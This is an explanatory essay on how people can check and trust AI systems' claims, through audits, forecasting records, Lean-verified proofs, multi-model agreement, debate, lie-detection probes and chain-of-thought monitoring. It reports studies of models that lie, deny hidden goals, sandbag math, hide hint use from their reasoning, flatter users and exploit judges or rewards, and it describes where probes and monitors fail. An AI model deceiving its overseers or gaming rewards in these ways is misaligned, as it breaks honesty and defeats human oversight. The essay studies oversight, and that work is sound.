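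Such checks take more work than calibration, because somebody has to find answers that the overseer doesn't have. For example, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) tested five AI systems in October 2026 on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet made public. Each system had one attempt per problem, and about 30 expert referees reviewed the answers double blind. The systems couldn't have read the solutions, and users who couldn't solve the problems themselves could still rely on the grades. But a system that solved all ten could still have a failure rate of up to 26% on such problems. The test also included only problems with proofs of at most 12 pages, so the results are weaker evidence about problems that need longer proofs.

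### Easy claims and rare ones

A random sample can satisfy every condition and still miss errors in the claims that matter most. Suppose a mistake in any of 100 of the agent's 10,000 claims would be very expensive, such as a claim that the company can safely delete old records. A random audit of 300 claims would include about three of those 100. If a third of the 100 were false and all the others were true, the audit would still find no false claims 37% of the time.

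The remedy is to sample the high-stakes claims separately, or to check all 100. This is possible only if the engineer can tell in advance which claims are high-stakes, and if there are enough of them to learn from. The company will switch off its old payment program only once, so there is no sample of similar decisions.

A long record of correct routine claims isn't enough to justify trust in rare or high-stakes ones. Rare claims are often harder, and the model has seen fewer examples of them. Even a dishonest speaker may also tell the truth when little depends on a claim, because lying would gain it little. In Arghal and colleagues' two-round game, the model bluffed more when the immediate fee mattered more. A user who had seen only its low-fee rounds would have overestimated its honesty.

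Suppose the engineer in the earlier example had checked all five modules that the agent reported as "unchanged" and found every report correct. That record would support the agent's claims about other modules, though five correct reports are still consistent with an error rate of 45%. It would provide hardly any support for the agent's next claim, that the company can safely delete its old transaction records.

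### Forecasts that come due

Forecasting is one of the few fields where nearly every claim gets feedback. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run a series of tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters on questions about the near future. Nobody can look up the answers in advance, and events later settle most of them. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus chose the comparison questions at random from a larger set and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

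*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against the professionals. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
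| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores are logarithmic, so a gap of 20 points means roughly that the professionals gave the actual outcome 22% more probability than the bots did, for instance 61% instead of 50%. A gap of 0.26 points means about a quarter of one percent more. The gap was widest in mid-2025 and had almost closed by the next round in the table, so an overseer who relied on the 2025 record in 2026 would have badly underrated the best bots. An old record can also lead an overseer to overrate a later version that is worse.

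The record applies only to the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08. In an individual ranking, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a separate benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what can be concluded from them. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. A record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040, and the models that made those forecasts will be long obsolete by the time they can be checked.

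Feedback of this kind lets people learn whom to trust without any view on the subject. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025) modeled this in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, starting from Goldman's question of how novices can trust supposed experts. The agents in their simulations were not told at the start who the experts were. Each agent's probability judgments came from a large set made by real people, and each agent gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed it. The agents came to defer to the better performers whether they learned only from their own experience or shared reputations, but sharing sped this up.

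Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulated agents could see who had performed better, so they did much better than the person in Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model, who never learned the answers and came to trust sources that shared a bias. The simulation's result suggests that companies using the same AI system would learn its strengths sooner if they pooled their audits. It is less informative about a source that behaves differently when nobody will find out, because the people whose judgments were used in the simulation had no reason to answer differently depending on the chance of feedback.

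### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes have every step of an argument checked instead of a sample. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean, the most popular such system among mathematicians, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps, its axioms or theorems it has already checked.

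Writing proofs in this form used to be slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI made it practical to write such proofs on a large scale in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26, 2026 that OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025. The proof checker Lean has accepted the models' proof.

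A mathematician can believe this result without finding it plausible, following the argument, or trusting OpenAI's models. Suppose somebody gives a conjecture a one in 1,000 chance of being true. Suppose also that an AI would produce a proof that Lean accepts for one in ten true conjectures, and that Lean would wrongly accept a "proof" of one in a million false ones. Out of a billion such conjectures, a million are true and 100,000 of those get an accepted proof, while only 999 of the false ones do. An accepted proof therefore raises the chance that the conjecture is true from 0.1% to 99%. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source was equally likely to make a false claim and a true one, whereas here an unreliable source can still make a false claim but will almost never have an accepted proof of it.

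Some experts already presume that an AI's proof is correct before they have worked through it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses OpenAI's solution to a problem that Yuen had partly solved in 2016. "I presume the proof is correct," Yuen writes, because there is supposedly a version in the proof assistant Lean, and adds that digesting the argument will take some time.

A remaining weakness is that somebody has to run the check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that when Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer quickly ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Most people will take someone else's word that such a proof passed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman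 calls belief in Lean-checked results "basically an appeal to authority" for a similar reason, which is that Friedman has not personally studied the proofs. That is fair, but the appeal is unusually safe because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check and expose a false report.

Lean can also contain mistakes. In 2026, its developers fixed a bug that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it rejects false proofs. Someone can also slip an extra assumption into a proof, though a computer can list the assumptions the proof uses. These risks are much smaller than the chance that a person overlooks an error in a long argument.

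### Does the formal statement mean what was intended?

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a human still has to judge whether the statement means what was intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup>. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false.

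People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. Xena makes a similar point about the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that the company Axiom recently formalized. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which apparently no human has carefully checked, and the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that make the statement false, but not against mistakes that make it too weak, because a weaker statement is easier to prove.

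The amount of reading required varies widely. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) discusses OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. One result is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so an expert can check it in minutes. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

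Some of OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match the paper it accompanies, and OpenAI never claimed that it all would. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, released in December 2026, has a similar gap. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, Lean checked that there is at least one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. A reader who knows only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily trust claims that Lean never checked.

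Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no automatic translator can be perfect.

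Neither point undermines the theorem. If the formal statement is right and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if the written version has errors. The impossibility result covers every possible text, but a mathematician needs to understand only one statement, which may be nine lines long. The mismatch does matter to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its intermediate steps. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

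The engineer could ask for the same kind of proof that the new payment program always gives the same result as the old one, which would cover every payment instead of a sample. But someone would first have to state formally what "the same result" means and what counts as a payment. If the statement covers only amounts of zero or more, but the company records refunds as negative amounts, Lean could accept a correct proof while every refund was wrong, because Lean doesn't check whether the statement leaves anything out. An engineer who knows how the company records refunds could spot the gap by reading one line of the statement.

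## Do second opinions and debates between AIs expose plausible falsehoods?

Most of the payment agent's claims will never come with a formal proof, and checking even a sample of them may take the engineer days. Asking other AI systems is much faster. The engineer could show the new code to several other models and see whether they agree that refunds still work, or have two models debate the question.

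### Ten opinions can be worth less than two

Agreement is strong evidence if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose two agents each get 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the new program wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only two or three questions, and 99.7% of the answers they agree on will be right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong on about 26. An engineer who accepted only the answers they agreed on would then avoid slightly under half of the first agent's errors, compared with 95% if the errors were independent.

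With more sources, it helps to calculate how many independent ones they are worth. If the errors of n equally accurate sources all have correlation c with one another, averaging their answers reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent sources would:

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here.

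Magnus's objection that asking several chatbots is hardly better than asking one therefore amounts to a claim that c is high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured c for nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

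All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would justify. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

Kohli counted as correct whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That explanation applies less to questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

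Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5. Some of the models' correlation would appear among any good forecasters, because an unlikely event makes all their forecasts wrong in the same direction.

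More capable models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but other good models are more likely to share the ones that remain.

For an overseer, the worst shared errors are those that people also find plausible. If training for human approval has taught several models to say what people would believe, they will agree most reliably on falsehoods that the engineer would have accepted anyway. Disagreement between models is still useful, because at least one of them must be wrong. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the two agents would disagree on about 48 questions, exposing an error each time. If they agree, the engineer would learn more by changing the method than by adding a third model. For example,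 replaying last month's payments can also mislead, but probably not for the same reasons that models misread code.

### Making the AIs argue

Debate creates disagreement deliberately by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a judge who is less capable than either of them decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems whose work people can't evaluate directly. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. For example, if a program's refunds don't work, a debater who says they do has to keep that claim consistent with everything else about the program, while the opponent needs to find only one refund that fails. The opponent has a reason to look for one because finding it wins the debate.

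Economists had found a similar benefit in rivalry between human advisers. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the outcome. These people can withhold facts, but they can't lie successfully, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they present. If their interests conflict enough, any mistaken decision will hurt someone who has the facts to correct it, so the decision-maker can reach the right decision without working out anyone's motives. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, by contrast, an engineer had to know how far the agent's goal differed from their own.

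AI debaters can lie, for instance by describing a failed refund that they never attempted. The economists' result therefore applies only as far as the judge can verify the facts the debaters cite.

### Debates with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debates help people reject plausible falsehoods. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

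Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, and each defended one of the two statements. People recruited online chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and were not allowed to look anything up. Another group questioned a single copy of the model, a "consultant" that defended either the true statement or the false one.

| | Debate | One-sided consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
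| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

The debate corrected nearly five people for every one it misled, and this improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The consultant made people much more confident but no more accurate.

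Only 53 of the 92 participants (58%) ended up with the right answer, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The gain was large partly because participants started out worse than chance. The false statements had been written to sound plausible, and about half the participants already believed something false about the wider topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft had ever flown reliably. The difference in final accuracy between the debate and consultant groups could also be due to chance. The experiment is decent evidence that debate moves people toward the truth, but the final verdicts weren't accurate enough for an engineer to rely on.

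Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 human participants in total. They also put people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and reached 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted more. In a separate experiment, people who discussed the question with each other after the debate did no better than before the discussion.

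### Debates with AI judges

Using people to judge every debate would be slow, so developers would like weaker AI models to do it. AI judges had mixed results in the study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other large models changed little.

These results don't rule out that AI judges can benefit from debate. The large models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debaters had little to add. In earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate did help AI judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge hadn't seen. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to answer from a point of view that included a false belief, so the judges that kept giving the false answer may just have been following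 instructions.

The panels of AI judges also offer evidence on correlated errors. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Panels of several different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among the copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. But the researchers also gave the mixed judges different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear that using different models caused the better results.

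Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate could produce better grades for training. In their version, a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic was assigned a position to defend. They tried five pairings of stronger and weaker models on 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check.

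In three pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when they heard the critic as well as the solver. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, with the share they accepted falling by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that matters most in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the solver to produce more like it.

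Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked only when a pairing of critic and judge met two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's statements as "claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize." In the pairings that failed, judges relied on the critic's testimony and checked the solution much less often once the critic had spoken.

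A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, so further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suggests that the engineer could have a second model critique the agent's report, then run the specific refund that will fail according to the critique.

The experiment covered only five pairings, so the two conditions are still a promising hypothesis. It also tested the grades without training any model on them. Carro and colleagues cite two projects from 2026 that did use debate in training. Wells and colleagues found that training with debate raised accuracy on math problems, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary feedback from an AI, it reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

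### Does the judge still go by what sounds right?

A skeptic could object that debate only moves the plausibility test from the claim to the arguments about it. An engineer who can't tell whether refunds work may be no better at telling which of two fluent debaters is right about them. Training debaters to win could make this worse, just as training on human approval taught Wen and colleagues' models to produce wrong answers that people missed. The human experiment partly supports this objection. Of the 45 people who began with a false belief about the wider topic, 25 still chose the false statement after reading a capable model's best case for the true one.

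Defenders of debate reply that the judge needn't weigh the whole argument, because the debaters can break it into parts until they disagree about something the judge can check. Suppose one debater gives a total for last month's 1,048,576 refunds, and the other says it is wrong. The opponent asks for a total for each half of the list. If the original total is false, either the two new totals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is also false. The opponent picks a false one and asks for that half to be split again. After 20 splits, a single refund remains, and the judge can look it up in the bank's records.

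The engineer doesn't have to judge whether the total, or either debater, sounds right. Checking only one refund in a million is enough, because an opponent who knows the correct figures will always lead the engineer to a mistake if there is one. A computer could add up these refunds without a debate, but a debate could split up other kinds of argument in the same way.

Debate exposes a plausible falsehood only if the opponent can find the mistake. A dishonest debater might build an argument so long and tangled that something in it must be wrong, but neither side can say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a more elaborate kind of debate to reduce it, but that work is theoretical.

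The opponent also must not share the defender's blind spots. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model. If two copies of the payment agent both overlook a function call that the compiler removes, neither will bring it up, however hard they try to win. They might argue about currency rounding instead, and the engineer would think the code had survived a hostile review.

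Finally, the judge has to check the claims made in the debate. The human participants read short debates about subjects they didn't know and couldn't consult any other source, so their results are weak evidence about debates that end in a fact the judge can look up. The programming and logic experiments are closer to that situation, and in them debate helped when the judges checked what the critic said.

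### Judging which research is worth doing

Some claims, like "this research proposal is worth pursuing", can't be broken down into facts that anyone can look up. Developers who want AI to do more research will need to know whether it can judge such claims. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one in each pair experienced researchers had preferred.

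Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model was clearly better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at carrying out tasks therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with researchers about which research is worth doing.

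The models made mistakes similar to those of a hurried human reader. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and models gave too much weight to how well it answered that question, despite instructions not to. A proposal can answer its question well and still be a poor use of a researcher's time. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

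The human figure of 77% describes researchers' agreement on unusually clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The 77% is also an approximation, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Among the 50 pairs where someone had, agreement was 83%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, which makes most comparisons between models meaningless.

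Nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A low score shows that a model's preferences differ from the researchers', but not necessarily that the model is wrong.

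Asking several AI judges probably wouldn't solve the problem. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models 80 choices between possible next steps for 19 recent machine learning papers. When models rejected what the papers' human authors had proposed, they often favored the same kind of alternative, such as testing a method at a larger scale. Trehan and Chopra don't assume that the human authors were right, so the models may sometimes have had the better idea. But if models share a preference for larger experiments, ten models recommending the same one could provide little more evidence than a single model would.

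## Can evidence about the model itself support trust in what it says?

The engineer can investigate the model that wrote the report instead of consulting more models. People ask whether a human witness was in a position to know and is being honest. The payment agent is competent about refunds if its internal representation of them usually matches what the program does, and sincere if its report matches that representation. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, evidence of either changes r, the overseer's initial trust, before the claim arrives, so it could give the engineer independent grounds for trust.

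### What the developer rewarded

A model's training is some evidence of what it will be good at. If the developer rewarded the agent whenever its programs passed their tests, the engineer has a reason to expect working programs. But that isn't a reason to trust the agent's reports about those programs. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, the models mentioned the hints in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

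Training is weaker evidence of what a model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might still represent it as blue, might come to represent it as green, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. They trained models to hold particular beliefs, then gave them unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter. Models trained to believe that the user was a man, or a woman, acted on that belief in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on a newer one. Models trained to do badly on math questions in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. The tasks didn't strictly require the belief, so even a model that held it firmly might not reach 100%. Cooney and colleagues designed this training themselves, and an engineer would know far less about the payment agent's training.

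Developers can also be wrong about what they rewarded. OpenAI tries not to reward models for how their written reasoning looks, since that could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded models this way. Anthropic had made the same mistake more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI investigated its own case and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* thought the evidence from that investigation removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This estimate is one person's judgment of OpenAI's account of its own training, and most overseers will have no better evidence to rely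 on.

### Does the model represent its statement as false?

As a language model produces text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations while a model makes true and false statements, using only statements that the model has been shown to know are true or know are false. They then train a classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart. The probe can then score new statements.

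A probe of this kind tests only sincerity. If the agent overlooked a missing function call and so represents "behavior unchanged" as true, even a perfect lie detector would pass the claim. The method also assumes that different lies leave a similar trace in the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the counterexample of a system that looks up its lies in a store of prewritten replies. A probe trained on some of those lies would have no pattern by which to recognize the rest.

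Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested three detectors on models they told to lie and on 13 models they trained to lie. One of the trained models used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

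| Detector | What it measures | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model favors yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of these models and one of their own. They trained their probes on about 153,000 conversations, and the most powerful probes took input from many words and several layers at once. They measured how often a probe gave a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing would achieve 50%. The result was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for the two with beliefs about gender,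 and 63% for the one trained to do badly at math. On the same measure, the three older detectors had median scores between 62% and 75%.

In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and one of them was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Nobody could have told the lies from the honest denials by their content or style.

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 statements are lies. A probe with those error rates would pass 879 statements, six of them lies, so a statement that passed would have a 0.7% chance of being a lie, down from 10%. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 might catch 65% of the lies and wrongly flag 35% of the honest statements. It would then pass 620 statements, 5.6% of them lies.

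The engineer can't tell which of these calculations applies to the payment agent without knowing how much its lies would resemble the ones in the tests. A probe may also have learned to detect something other than lying, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues showed in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They told Meta's Llama 3.3 to answer questions such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, then supplied either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes they tested tended to rank the obedient wrong answer as the more truthful. (The exception got another of their tests completely backwards.)

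The engineer asked the agent to keep behavior unchanged, so a probe that had learned to detect disobedience might pass the claim "behavior unchanged" even if the agent internally represented it as false. Some probes also partly tracked how likely the model was to give a given answer, which comes close to a plausibility test inside the model.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe to avoid these mistakes, and it scored at least 97.6% in all their tests on Llama. They expect that other misleading patterns remain. On another model, one older probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for known patterns, but mostly classified truths as falsehoods when the model was playing a character such as a flat-earther.

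### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be good evidence because the model uses it to work out the answer. An overseer, or another model, can check it for signs that the agent skipped a test or guessed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to compare reading the reasoning with looking only at a model's actions and answers. Reading the reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting, and more so when models reasoned for longer.

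OpenAI found that written reasoning revealed very little on a task designed to expose reasoning about sycophancy. This is a serious gap for an overseer, because a sycophantic answer is one the overseer already finds plausible.

Young measured how often written reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer. He gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a user's suggestion that a particular answer was right. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to sycophancy.

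Suppose an engineer's remark that refunds should be fine sways 200 of an agent's 1,000 answers. If the agent acknowledged the influence as rarely as the ByteDance model did, 921 answers would come with reasoning that didn't mention the remark, and 121 of those (13%) would have been swayed by it. At the DeepSeek model's rate, only 2.4% of the answers without a mention would have been swayed. The lack of a mention is therefore informative only if somebody has measured how often this particular model omits such influences.

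### Asking the model

The engineer can also ask the agent how sure it is, whether it made mistakes and whether it had any aim besides the task.

Confidence is the easiest of these to test. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. But the experiment by Arghal and colleagues showed that a model's overconfidence can grow when it stands to gain from bluffing, so subtracting a constant amount from its stated confidence won't correct the problem. An accurate model can also be poorly calibrated. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* cites a medical benchmark on which highly accurate models could still be unreliable at noticing that none of the available answers was correct.

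A model's report about its own honesty can be informative if the overseer sees the probabilities behind the answer as well as the words. After each of their models' denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" They compared the model's probability of admitting a lie with its probability of denying one. This separated lies from honest denials about as well as their main probe, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8%. A lying model could still be more likely to say "yes" than "no", but by a smaller margin than an honest one, and an overseer who reads only the word "yes" can't see that margin.

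A model's final answers tend to reveal less than the reasoning behind them. Young searched for keywords that acknowledged a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI likewise found that follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" helped a monitor less when it saw only the model's reply than when it also saw the reasoning behind it. An engineer who asks an agent whether it skipped any checks should also read the reasoning behind its answer.

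Developers can also train models to admit misbehavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method in which a model reports when it has broken instructions or taken shortcuts. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), say they reward this separate report only for honesty. They compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and still keep whatever it gained from the misbehavior. They hypothesize that models will learn to confess fully because lying in the confession earns no reward.

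Confession training depends on the grader recognizing a false confession. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* includes the objection that verifying an AI's report that "this is fine" takes as much work as checking the original answer. Confession training can still help with errors that people wouldn't have spotted, as long as the model is bad at predicting what it can get away with. If it predicts this well, the reward favors saying whatever the grader would believe, as with the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described.

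### Reliable in general, or reliable this time?

None of this lets the engineer follow everything that happens inside the agent. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argued that people can be justified in trusting a process they can't follow. They were writing about computer simulations, which often involve too many steps for anyone to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning it yields true results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence of reliability: tests that verify and validate the simulation, results that hold up when conditions vary, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

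The view transfers fairly well to AI. It gives a principled reason to accept an agent's claims based on audits and track records, without asking whether the agent understands anything. But unlike a simulation, an AI system can adjust its output to what its users want to hear, so its reliability may depend more on who is asking and what is at stake.

The main objection is that the engineer needs to know whether the agent is reliable about this particular claim. As *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* points out, a source can be right on average and still fail to recognize the limits of its reliability in a specific case. Suppose an audit finds that 99% of the agent's claims about refunds are true, but this claim concerns a bank that changed its rules yesterday. Even if the 99% figure is correct for refund claims overall, it may not apply to this one.

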